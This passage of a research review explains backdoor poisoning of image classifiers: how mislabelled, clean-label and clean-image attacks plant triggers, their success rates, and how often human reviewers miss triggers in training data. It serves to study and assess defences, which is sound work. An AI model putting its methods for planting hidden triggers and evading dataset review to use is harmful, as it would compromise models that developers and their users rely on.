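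Across all the attacks, viewers noticed an average of 75.9% of the altered pictures with the original alongside, 62.2% with sample pictures and 67.9% with no reference. Backdoor patches were the easiest to spot, at around 90% in every group. The warp was the hardest backdoor trigger to spot, at 28.5%, 17.8% and 32.6% in the same order. Liu and colleagues conclude that most published attacks are not stealthy to human viewers, and their results support this for patches and for most added noise.

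*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a trigger that people can't see. Its attack, InvLBA, adds the trigger while an image generator is producing extra training pictures. The researchers showed 20 people groups of five pictures, one poisoned and four clean, and asked them to pick the poisoned one. They used 200 groups from each of three datasets and told people beforehand what backdoor triggers typically look like. People chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing, and their error rate on each dataset was within a percentage point of chance. One reason may be that generated pictures have flaws of their own, which Xiang and colleagues acknowledge make triggers harder to identify.

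A trigger's strength can matter as much as its type. *Sneaky Spikes* asked 25 people to find one altered recording among four. With the paper's faintest type of trigger, 96% found the altered recording at a high strength and 4% at a low one. The paper concludes that people can't detect the weaker version. But only one person chose correctly, and guessing would have produced about six correct answers, so something in the clean recordings may have drawn people's choices.

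Quieter triggers are also harder to notice in sound. In *FlowMur* (2023), 20 volunteers listened to recordings and called them clean or suspicious, or said they were unsure. They easily heard a trigger when the speech was 100 times as powerful as the trigger, but mostly missed it when the speech was 1,000 or 10,000 times as powerful.

### Why the fooling rates don't line up

Much of the gap between the fooling rates of 80.2% for InvLBA and 28.0% for WaNet comes from the format of the tests, so the rates don't show that people find the first trigger almost three times as hard to spot. A rate of 50% in Nguyen and Tran's test would mean that viewers couldn't tell triggered pictures from clean ones at all, while in Xiang and colleagues' test it would mean that viewers found the poisoned picture half the time, two and a half times as often as by chance.

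The formats also differ in whether being more suspicious can raise a person's detection rate. People who judge pictures one at a time can catch more triggers simply by flagging more pictures, but they can't do this when they have to pick one picture out of five. The detection rate alone doesn't show whether this has happened. Liu and colleagues' viewers caught more altered pictures with no reference than with sample pictures, and the researchers took this as evidence against the idea that people who don't know the dataset miss altered pictures. But the detection rate rose by less than six percentage points, while the share of clean pictures that viewers flagged rose by 11, from 12.5% to 23.7%. The viewers were more suspicious without the samples, but there's little sign that they were better at telling altered pictures from clean ones.

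For a fairer comparison, the table shows both rates side by side for warping, the trigger that most of the studies tested. It includes a test from *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024), in which 22 people judged computer-generated faces.

| Test | Warped pictures that viewers flagged | Clean pictures that viewers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tran: road signs, briefed viewers | 61.4% | 17.4% |
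| Wang and colleagues: photographs, briefed viewers | 57.7% | 28.5% |
| Liu and colleagues: original alongside | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| Liu and colleagues: sample pictures shown | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Liu and colleagues: no reference | 32.6% | 23.7% |
| *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*: generated faces | 6.8% | 2.3% |

Viewers flagged warped pictures more often than clean ones in every test, by about five to 44 percentage points. The five-point gap was for faces, and those percentages could come from only 44 judgements per method. That would mean viewers flagged three warped faces and one clean one, a difference that could easily be chance. Detection rates for other triggers also vary between studies. Viewers flagged 61% of the faces with a white square in the corner, whereas Nguyen and Tran's viewers caught 91% of the patched road signs.

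### What changes the answer

Seeing the original makes the largest difference for triggers that alter the whole picture. Viewers noticed the Instagram filter 98.6% of the time beside the original, against 33% to 39% without it. The similarity measures also predict people's judgements better when viewers can see the original, because the viewers are then comparing two pictures, as the measures do. Liu and colleagues calculated the correlation between each measure's ranking of the attacks and a ranking by how often people noticed them, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For PSNR, the correlation was −0.82 with the original alongside, −0.59 with sample pictures and −0.48 with no reference. For LPIPS, it was 0.78, 0.64 and 0.59. Without the original, the measures did better when the researchers looked only at noise-based attacks, where the strength of the noise largely determines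 whether anyone sees it.

Briefing viewers probably also helps them notice triggers. People caught most of the warped pictures only in the two tests where researchers had explained each trigger beforehand. Those tests also used different images from the others, so the effect of the briefing alone is unknown. A real reviewer wouldn't know which trigger to look for, and wouldn't expect half the pictures to contain one.

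Whether people notice a trigger also depends on the picture. Liu and colleagues found that small patches were harder to spot in larger images, and that noise was harder to spot in busy photographs than on a plain background such as a blue sky. Viewers wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs. Without a reference, they flagged 48.8% of clean pictures in MNIST-M, a set of digits on patches of photographs, which look strange even without a trigger. Results from tiny or odd-looking pictures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

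### Checking a training set

Someone checking training data has to find a few poisoned examples among many clean ones. In a study by Liu and colleagues, viewers with reference samples took a median of 66 seconds to judge 20 pictures, or 3.3 seconds each. At that pace, one person would need about 46 hours to check CIFAR-10 and almost 1,200 to check ImageNet. *Sneaky Spikes* calls full inspection impractical because developers may train models on billions of examples.

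Wrong flags are a bigger problem than time. Suppose an attacker has warped 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 pictures, and the reviewer performs as Liu and colleagues' viewers did with sample pictures. The reviewer would flag 89 of the warped pictures and about 6,170 of the clean ones, so only about one flagged picture in 70 would be poisoned. If the attacker had used a patch instead, the reviewer would catch most of the poisoned pictures, notice the repeated square, and could then search for it with a program. A small random sample might be enough to find the patch, though with 1% poisoning a sample of 200 pictures would contain no poisoned ones about 13% of the time.

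Someone who has the original files can use a program to compare them with the poisoned copies and find any change, even one too faint to see. A wrong label can also reveal a poisoned example, however faint the trigger is, so some attackers leave the labels correct.

Paid participants may not look carefully at the images. Liu and colleagues first tried to run their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. As a check, they included some pairs of identical pictures and some pairs of completely different ones. Across 200 questionnaires, the workers called about half of each kind different, which is what random clicking would produce. The researchers gave up on the platform, partly because of cost.

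### Noticing a trigger in use

The trigger can be much stronger when the model is in use than in the training data. Tajalli and colleagues measured both for Narcissus, an attack that leaves labels correct. On CIFAR-10, the typical change to a pixel was about 16 on the 255-point scale in the poisoned training pictures and about 46 in the triggered test pictures. Two other attacks in the study also used stronger triggers at test time. People who fail to spot the poisoned training pictures might therefore still notice the trigger later, so researchers need to specify which kind of picture they showed.

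A reviewer can also go through a training set at leisure, whereas a deployed classifier often handles each input in a fraction of a second with no person involved. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who does look will rarely have an untriggered version for comparison. They argue that a trigger should be judged by whether it fits the scene, and the study of generated faces gives this some support. Viewers in that study flagged 14% of the pictures whose trigger was an exaggerated smile, and 9% of those whose trigger was an exaggerated smile on a younger-looking face. A visible trigger can also escape suspicion because its purpose isn't obvious. Anyone could see the yellow note on Gu and colleagues' stop sign, but a passer-by would have had no reason to connect it with a road-sign classifier.

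## How mislabelled training examples implant the backdoor

The oldest way to plant a backdoor is to add a trigger to some training pictures and label them wrongly. Two papers from 2017 established the method. Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest training service could plant a backdoor this way, and Chen and colleagues showed that someone could do it just by adding pictures to a training set. Researchers now use both attacks mainly as standard tests for newer work.

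### The basic procedure

Gu and colleagues copy a random share of the training images, add the trigger to each copy and give the copies the target label. They then train the model as usual on the originals and the copies together. This is called mislabelled poisoning, or dirty-label poisoning in much of the literature, because the copies have the wrong labels, such as "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign.

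The originals keep their correct labels, so only the trigger distinguishes a poisoned copy from its original. Many later studies instead alter the chosen pictures in place, which removes the originals from the training set. The model still learns what to answer when there is no trigger from the remaining clean pictures of stop signs.

The researchers also controlled the training. In some runs the training error did not settle, so they changed settings such as the size of each weight update.

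### Why the model learns both tasks

An attacker who could redesign the model might use one network to classify the picture, another to detect the trigger and a third to select between their outputs. In the set-up that Gu and colleagues studied, the customer fixes the model's structure, so a single ordinary network has to do all three tasks. Training produces such a network because doing all three gives the lowest loss.

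Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, describe training on poisoned data as two tasks whose losses add up. If p is the poisoning rate, the average loss is

L = (1 − p) × (average loss on clean examples) + p × (average loss on poisoned examples).

The usual loss for one example is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the label in the file. The loss is 0.02 when q is 98% and 4.6 when q is 1%.

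Suppose a training set has 2,000 road-sign pictures in three classes. It includes 600 clean stop signs and 40 triggered stop signs with the label "speed limit". Three possible models would have these losses:

- A model that ignores the trigger gives 98% to the true class of every picture and 1% to each of the others. Its average loss is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.11. The poisoned pictures are 2% of the data but account for more than 80% of this loss.
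- A model that calls every stop sign a speed limit fits the 40 poisoned pictures but gets the 600 clean stop signs wrong. Its average loss is about 1.4.
- A model that does the ordinary task and answers "speed limit" when it detects the trigger gives 98% to every label in the file. Its average loss is 0.02.

A model could also reach a loss of 0.02 by memorising the 40 poisoned pictures one by one, but the backdoor would then fail on new pictures containing the trigger. Learning the trigger is easier because all 40 pictures share it. Wu and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples change the weights in similar directions because they all have the same target label, whereas clean examples change them in more varied directions because their labels differ.

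Measurements mostly fit this account. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In every case, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. But Wu and colleagues found that with BadNets, the model sometimes learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones, and the attack still had a high success rate.

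### Why clean test pictures don't reveal the rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) explains mathematically how a model can follow the trigger rule without changing its answers on clean data. If the model has capacity that the ordinary task doesn't use, it can learn the trigger rule as well, which the paper describes as "learning two classifiers in one".

The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "3" if the sum is positive and "8" if it is negative. Suppose that one corner pixel is 0 in every clean picture, and that the sums for clean pictures lie between −4 and 4. If poisoned training sets that pixel's weight to −10 and the trigger raises the pixel to 1, the sum drops by 10, so the classifier labels every triggered picture "8". Testing on any number of clean pictures would not reveal the backdoor,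 because the weight has no effect when the pixel is 0.

Manoj and Blum prove that attacks of this kind work on a broad family of models with unused capacity. They also prove that such attacks are impossible in some learning problems, because a model can't fit the poisoned examples without getting ordinary data wrong.

Photographs rarely have a pixel that is always black, so a network usually has to build a detector for the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a model small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron with the output

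f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The linear part, w·x + c, does the ordinary classification. The squared term responds to inputs that lie far along one direction, u, and β sets its weight. Training sets β to zero on clean data but makes it negative on poisoned data, and a negative β pushes strongly triggered inputs towards the target class. The main analysis assumes that u already points along the trigger, but the researchers found that ordinary training brings u fairly close to the trigger's direction.

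In this model, the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so cutting the share to a tenth cuts the loss to about a hundredth. In one test, Seddik and Seddik used simulated data with the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s and poisoned 1% of one class. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% of the time without it, and clean accuracy didn't change.

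Large networks can lose more accuracy than this. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) trained BadNets models on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. It compared each with a twin trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to create a backdoor. Over eleven repeats, the twins were 2.06 percentage points more accurate on average. Part of the difference may be because the poisoned models had about 5,000 fewer correctly labelled pictures to learn from.

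### BadNets on digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues first tested the procedure on MNIST, with a small network that classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so the trigger was about as easy to learn as possible.

Using a single pixel as the trigger, the researchers trained 90 models, one for each way of misreading one digit as another. No model missed the target digit on more than 0.09% of images with the trigger. On clean images, the models' error rates ranged from 0.05 percentage points below the unpoisoned model's to 0.17 points above it.

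In a harder version, the trigger shifted every digit by one, so the model had to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. It failed to output the shifted digit for 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the unpoisoned model. Nines were the hardest digit with or without the trigger, with a 0.99% error rate both times, which suggests that most of the failures were ordinary mistakes in reading the digit.

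The road-sign experiments were more realistic. The 8,612 photographs showed American signs at many sizes and angles, and the researchers scaled the trigger to fit each sign. They trained three models, each with a different trigger, to classify stop signs bearing that trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
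|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | not tested |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The paper reports that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. That is true of the square and flower models, but the bomb model lost 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy on real speed-limit signs, the target class, fell further, by between 3.6 and 12 points. A customer who knew the expected accuracy for each class might have noticed a problem with the bomb model.

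### Retraining on Swedish signs

Developers often download a trained model and adapt it to a new task, which is called transfer learning. To test whether a backdoor survives this, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American traffic signs and retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish ones. They kept the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and trained the last three layers from scratch to sort signs into five new classes.

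The model retrained from the backdoored American one classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A model retrained from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the first model and 2.5 in the second. Some neurons that had responded to the trigger in the backdoored American model still did so after retraining.

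The backdoor survived retraining in a much weaker form. It no longer produced an output of the attacker's choice, and the model still classified most triggered signs correctly, whereas the American model that sent triggered signs to random wrong classes had misclassified nearly all of them. The paper's abstract reports a 25% drop in accuracy after retraining, but that figure comes from a strengthened attack in which the researchers edited the American model's weights directly. One strengthened model scored 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs, but its accuracy on clean ones also fell, to 68.3%.

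The researchers also looked at how a backdoored model might reach a developer. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models, listed 22 models without a checksum, a code that lets users verify that a file is the one its author published. Another model's file didn't match its checksum, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this.

### An attacker who can only add data

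Gu and colleagues' results depend on a dishonest trainer, whereas Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only add pictures to the training data. Chen's group used a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images and made the poisoned examples from a separate set of pictures.

In the smallest attack, the attacker chose one photograph of a face, made five copies with slight random noise and labelled them as another person. In all ten repeats, the model trained with these copies identified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies as that person. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed, staying between 97.50% and 97.85%.

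The test pictures were near-duplicates of the poisoned ones, so the experiment shows that the model learned one photograph, but not that it would misidentify the same person in a new one. The attack is also closer to targeted poisoning than to an ordinary backdoor, because nobody can add the trigger to a different picture.

The five poisoned pictures made up a much larger share of the pictures under the target's name than of the full 600,000. In each pass through the data, the training drew 90 pictures of every person. For a target with the average number of pictures, about 470, the poisoned ones would make up about 1% of the pictures drawn under that name. For a target with only 100, they would make up nearly 5%. The training ran for 450 passes, so each poisoned picture could be used many times.

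The researchers then used triggers that could go on any face. After they pasted medium-sized glasses onto 57 faces, about 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The paper gives the rate for purple sunglasses as both "over 90%" and "around 90%". Other glasses didn't activate the backdoor.

Patterns blended over the whole picture needed about 115 poisoned examples. With that many, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with a cartoon and 97% with random pixels, but both triggers were stronger in testing than in training. When the random pattern was equally faint in training and testing, the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time.

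Chen and colleagues also attacked VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million clean pictures of faces. This time, they trained only the last layer on the poisoned data. Five examples were still enough for a single photograph. The cartoon became much harder to plant, needing 1,154 examples for a success rate of 92.7%. The random pattern became easier, and 11 examples were enough for it to succeed 99.9% of the time. The last layer can only combine features that the earlier layers already detect, so the difference presumably depends on how strongly those features respond to each pattern.

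### Why one photograph needs fewer examples than a pattern

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how many inputs each backdoor has to cover. Copies of one photograph are almost identical, so the model only has to change its answer for a tiny range of inputs. Nearly everything in the picture, including the face, hair and background, helps to identify it.

The glasses have to work on anyone who wears them, so the model must give the target's name even when everything else in the picture points to one of more than a thousand other people. It also has to learn to link the wrong label to the glasses rather than the faces. If only five different people wore the glasses in the poisoned examples, the model could fit the labels by memorising five faces. Each additional face makes memorising harder and the glasses a better explanation for the label, because they are the only thing the pictures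 have in common.

The counts of 5, 57 and 115 are not precise minimums, because the experiments used different triggers, strengths and tests, and the researchers tried only certain numbers of poisoned examples.

### How researchers use these attacks now

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored models, lists BadNets as the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. Newer papers still use it to test their methods. *SemPurify* (2026), a defence that tries to remove triggers from images, uses BadNets as its standard patch attack. It also uses two versions of Chen and colleagues' blended attack, one with noise and one with a meaningful picture.

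In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the attacks most often used to test them were BadNets and the blended attack, a choice they call "arguably outdated". They also ran both attacks on four common types of undefended network, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. On average, BadNets succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and 80% to 83% on ImageNet. The blended attack was less consistent. On CIFAR-100 it succeeded 99% of the time against a vision transformer but only 37% to 51% against the three convolutional networks.

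In the same experiments, poisoning sometimes lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, BadNets reduced the average clean accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used network, from 76.9% to 68.5%, but it didn't reduce the vision transformer's.

Attacks with the same name can also differ. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which studies networks that take other networks as input, trained 200 backdoored models with each of three attacks. Its "Blended" trigger is a faint patch of three by three pixels, whereas the original by Chen and colleagues covered the whole picture, so the success rates of the two versions are not directly comparable.

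Abad and colleagues' larger concern is that most of the defences they reviewed had been tested only against poisoning with mislabelled examples. Those tests provide little evidence of how well the defences work when every poisoned example has a label that looks correct.

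## Poisoned examples with correct labels or untouched images

A reviewer can notice mislabelled poisoned pictures even if the trigger is invisible, because a picture of a dog labelled "bird" is clearly wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that finding such pictures can take little work. They poisoned 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 pictures they knew to be clean, and used it to calculate the loss on every picture in the poisoned set. About 20 of the 300 pictures with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas 300 random pictures would contain fewer than one poisoned picture on average. At the 3.3 seconds per picture that Liu and colleagues measured, one person could check those 300 in about 17 minutes. About 80 poisoned pictures would remain in the dataset, but the reviewer would know what to search for.

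Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem. The attacker alters pictures, but every altered picture still has a label that looks correct.

### Why a correct label makes the trigger easy to ignore

The simplest clean-label attack adds the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class. To make a model classify any picture containing a small square as "bird", the attacker puts the square on pictures of birds. This mostly fails because the model can learn to predict the label from the bird without using the square.

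When a poisoned image has a false label, learning the trigger removes a large loss, as in the earlier road-sign example. But if an image labeled "bird" does show a bird, the model can assign "bird" a probability of 98% from the content alone. The loss is then 0.02, so learning the trigger can barely reduce it.

Turner and colleagues tried this attack on each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Even with the patch on a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 pictures, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. When the pictures were mislabelled, just 75 were enough for a very effective attack. The usual poisoning rate is a share of the whole training set, which makes 1,250 pictures 2.5%. Many clean-label papers instead report a share of the target class, which on CIFAR-10 is ten times as high.

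Other researchers have had similar trouble. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that the simple attack needed to poison about 70% of the target class. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) report in *Deep Learning Backdoors* that the early attack with sinusoidal stripes needed more than 30%, and more than 40% to work well. In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put a patch on half the target class and got a success rate of 5.5%.

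The exception is *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reports 37.2% with a patch on only 500 pictures, a tenth of the class. It also reports that black-and-white patches worked much better than single-colour ones, so patch design may explain part of the gap.

### Making the picture harder to learn from

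To get a model to learn the trigger, Turner and colleagues alter the poisoned pictures so that their content is weaker evidence for their labels. Suppose a model assigns only 30% probability to "bird" based on the content of an altered bird picture. The loss is then 1.2, which the model can reduce substantially by learning the trigger.

They tested two ways of doing this. One uses an image generator to shift the picture slightly towards another class, so that a frog looks a little like a horse. The other adds an adversarial perturbation designed to confuse a separately trained classifier. In both cases the attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the original label. Larger changes made the attack more successful but the labels less believable, so the researchers kept the changes small enough that every picture they inspected still matched its label.

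With 75 altered pictures, the adversarial version succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at its usual level, which was 92% when training included random crops and flips and 87% when it didn't. However, when the researchers altered every picture in the target class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and failed to recognise the class without it.

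Two further results support the explanation. During training, the model's loss on the altered pictures was as low as on clean ones, but its loss on the same pictures without the trigger stayed high, so the model was using the trigger to classify them. The researchers also added random noise to the pictures before adding the trigger. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker. They suggest that a model trained on pictures with almost no content learns to use the trigger only when a picture contains no other evidence, so the trigger has less effect on ordinary test pictures. Adversarial perturbations leave conflicting evidence in the picture, so the model has to learn to follow the trigger despite that evidence.

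The altered pictures are correctly labelled, but in the standard version of the attack they have a visible patch in the corner. With that patch, 75 pictures were enough, but the attack needed about 300 when the patch was much fainter.

An attacker can also look for pictures that are already hard to learn. An earlier selection rule counts how often the network learns and then forgets each picture during training. Wu, Sun and colleagues also consider which wrong classes the network confuses each picture with. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned.

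| Trigger | Random pictures | Most often forgotten | Best version of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 37.2% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| Blended pattern | 53.4% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Faint colour change (blue only) | 1.4% | 74.4% | 82.5% |

Choosing the pictures made a useless faint trigger effective, and clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 95%. Most of the gain came from the older rule, though. The researchers tested four versions of the new rule, and the last column gives the best result for each trigger. With the patch, one version reached 68.7%, which was worse than the older rule, so an attacker who couldn't test all four might gain little from the new method. Attackers also need to see the rest of the dataset to learn which pictures a network forgets.

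### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

In all these attacks, a reviewer could in principle find the trigger in the training set. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack in which the training set doesn't contain the trigger.

A network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and the last layer uses those numbers to choose a class. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify unicycles with a certain patch as partridges. The attacker adds the patch to pictures of unicycles and uses a publicly available network to compute their representations. The attacker then makes small changes to pictures of partridges until their representations resemble those of the patched unicycles. The changed pictures still look like partridges to a person, and their labels are correct. A classifier trained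 on them learns to classify that kind of representation as a partridge, so it later classifies patched unicycles as partridges too.

Saha and colleagues tested ten pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 altered pictures to 800 clean ones in the target class. The altered pictures reduced the classifiers' accuracy on patched victim-class pictures from 98.7% to 43.7%, and their accuracy on clean pictures by about one point. Mislabelled pictures with a visible patch reduced accuracy on patched pictures to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective here.

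But the conditions favoured the attacker, because each classifier had only two classes and the developer retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker already knew. In a related test, accuracy on patched pictures was 50.4% when the developer retrained one layer and 64.6% when the developer retrained three. With 20 classes, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time against one chosen victim class, but only 30.7% when the patch had to work on every class.

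A developer who trains a whole network from scratch will get different internal representations, so the match no longer holds. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by imitating the effect that mislabelled, triggered pictures would have on training. Every training picture pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the attack makes small changes to pictures in the target class so that their combined push resembles the one those mislabelled pictures would give. The attacker estimates these pushes with a stand-in model.

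On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 85.3% of the time with 500 altered pictures and 24.7% with 50. On ImageNet, it succeeded 44% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. That rate equals about 650 pictures, all from the target class, so the attacker altered roughly half of that class.

Souri and colleagues also tested the older attacks on networks trained from scratch, with the same limit on changes to each pixel. Averaged over three types of network, Sleeper Agent succeeded 80.5% of the time, Hidden Trigger 4.1% and Turner and colleagues' attack 3.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Turner and colleagues' attack, because Souri's team had to make its patch much fainter than the original to meet the limit.

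Sleeper Agent is designed to work on one victim class, and its success varied widely with the choice of classes. It also depends on the stand-in network resembling the victim network. When the researchers designed the changes on one type of network and trained another type on the altered images, average success was about 30%. Using several types of stand-in raised it to between 54% and 58%.

### Fitting the trigger to the target class

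Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks to triggers unrelated to the target class. Their attack, Narcissus, computes a pattern that, when added to images of the target class, makes a stand-in model even more confident that they belong to that class. A model trained on images with this pattern tends to treat it as another typical feature of the class, like the beak in pictures of birds.

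The attacker needs examples of the target class and some public pictures of the same general kind, but no training pictures from the other classes. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition dataset built from many people's photographs, where a participant can alter their own pictures without knowing who else is in the dataset.

With 50 pictures poisoned on Tiny ImageNet (0.05% of the training set and a tenth of the target class), Narcissus succeeded 85.8% of the time, while earlier clean-label attacks succeeded at most 1.7% of the time. Zeng and colleagues also got the attack to work with physical objects.

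As with Lin and colleagues' attack, IU, some of this success may come from the pattern itself, which might also fool models without a backdoor. Huynh and colleagues describe Narcissus as quite similar to an adversarial attack. Their own attack, COMBAT, alternates between training a network that generates triggers and training a stand-in for the victim model. The generator also tended to produce patterns that fooled models without a backdoor, so they required that a cleanly trained classifier still recognise the triggered pictures correctly. This makes their results better evidence of a backdoor.

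When half the target class in CIFAR-10 was altered, COMBAT succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the stripes, 65.7% for Turner and colleagues' attack and 60.9% for Sleeper Agent. Souri and colleagues had reported a much higher rate for Sleeper Agent with a fifth as many altered pictures, possibly because they allowed larger changes to each pixel.

The attacker may not need a stand-in model. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives its trigger from a formula, without training anything or looking at the victim's data, and reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. However, *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than those that use mislabelled examples. Clean-label attacks with near-perfect success rates usually depend on altering a large part of one class or knowing a lot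 about the victim's model.

### Poisoning generated pictures

Developers with few photographs sometimes use an image generator to make extra training pictures from them. Each generated picture gets the label of its original, so an attacker who controls the generator can poison the pictures without changing a label. Xiang and colleagues found that existing clean-label triggers were much less effective on generated pictures than on photographs.

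Their explanation resembles Turner and colleagues'. They added triggers to pictures from the target class and measured how confident an unpoisoned model remained in the correct label. The more confident it is, the less a model in training needs the trigger. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, average confidence was 33% for photographs and 45% for generated pictures. On a dataset of pets, it was 29% and 30%, so the explanation fits the ImageNet subset much better.

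Their attack, InvLBA, changes the generator's internal representation of a picture partway through generation instead of changing pixels afterwards. The broad content is settled by then, and the remaining steps blend the change into the picture. These changes lowered the unpoisoned model's confidence to 38% on the ImageNet subset and 23% on pets. Xiang and colleagues report that InvLBA increased attack success by 46.43% on average with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

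The researchers train InvLBA's trigger by rewarding changes that make a stand-in classifier more confident in the target class, which doesn't fit well with their explanation. InvLBA may therefore work partly as Narcissus does, by adding features that already suggest the class. They also give the stand-in the same structure as the victim, which helps the attacker.

### Changing only the labels

In clean-image poisoning, the attacker changes some labels and leaves every training picture untouched. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects its own pictures and pays an outside firm to label them. The firm can't alter the pictures, but it controls the labels used to train the model.

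Since the attacker can't add a trigger, the trigger has to be a feature that some pictures already have. An early attack targeted models that list every object in a scene. Its trigger was a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and it gave false labels to the pictures that contained all three. The attacker then had to wait for such a scene or arrange one, because the attack had no way to add the combination to an existing picture.

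Using natural features as triggers also tends to lower clean accuracy. Suppose an attacker relabels pictures with green backgrounds as "bird". The model may then classify any picture with a green background as a bird. If 5% of ordinary test pictures have green backgrounds, accuracy could fall by up to five percentage points, which a developer who monitors accuracy might notice.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, published in 2026, presents an attack called GCB that is meant to avoid this loss. GCB trains an image generator to find a feature that varies within every class and is easy for a network to detect. On most datasets the feature involved colour, and on MNIST it was stroke thickness. The attacker leaves the training pictures unaltered and relabels only the few that show the feature most clearly. To activate the backdoor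 once the model is in use, the attacker runs an input through the generator, which exaggerates the feature.

On CIFAR-100, GCB succeeded 92.1% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The rate is a share of the pictures outside the target class, so 0.5% is about 250 wrong labels. At 0.1%, or about 50 wrong labels, success fell to 45.9%. On CIFAR-10, GCB succeeded 98.5% of the time at 0.1%. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the training data still succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100.

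The generator might have succeeded by destroying the content of the pictures, so the researchers trained a new model on CIFAR-10 pictures that all had the trigger and their correct labels. This model classified 91.2% of such pictures correctly, compared with 93.9% for a model trained and tested on ordinary ones, so most of the content was still there. The tests favoured the attacker in one way, because the generator received the true class of each test picture, which a real attacker would have to supply or guess.

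Earlier clean-image attacks generally did less well in the GCB paper's comparisons. FLIP, which chooses false labels so that training imitates the effect of an artificial trigger, succeeded 86.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the victim model resembled the attacker's stand-in model, but only 3.4% of the time against a vision transformer. On a dataset of scenes with several objects, the older attack based on object combinations succeeded more often than GCB, 87.5% of the time compared with 67.5%. But it also cut the model's average precision on the victim class to 74.8%, compared with 93.5% under GCB.

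### What each attacker controls and who could notice

The table compares the three arrangements, assuming that a reviewer looks at the right examples.

| | Mislabelled poisoning | Clean-label poisoning | Clean-image poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Pictures and their labels | Pictures, usually from the target class | Labels only |
| Who might have that control | A supplier of finished datasets | Someone whose photographs a developer collects and labels | A labelling contractor |
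| Reviewer who checks labels against pictures | Can catch it | Will usually miss it | Can catch it |
| Reviewer who looks for odd patterns | Can catch visible triggers | Can catch visible triggers, but not ones absent from the data | Has nothing artificial to find |
| Reviewer who compares pictures with the originals | Can catch it | Can catch it | Will find no difference |

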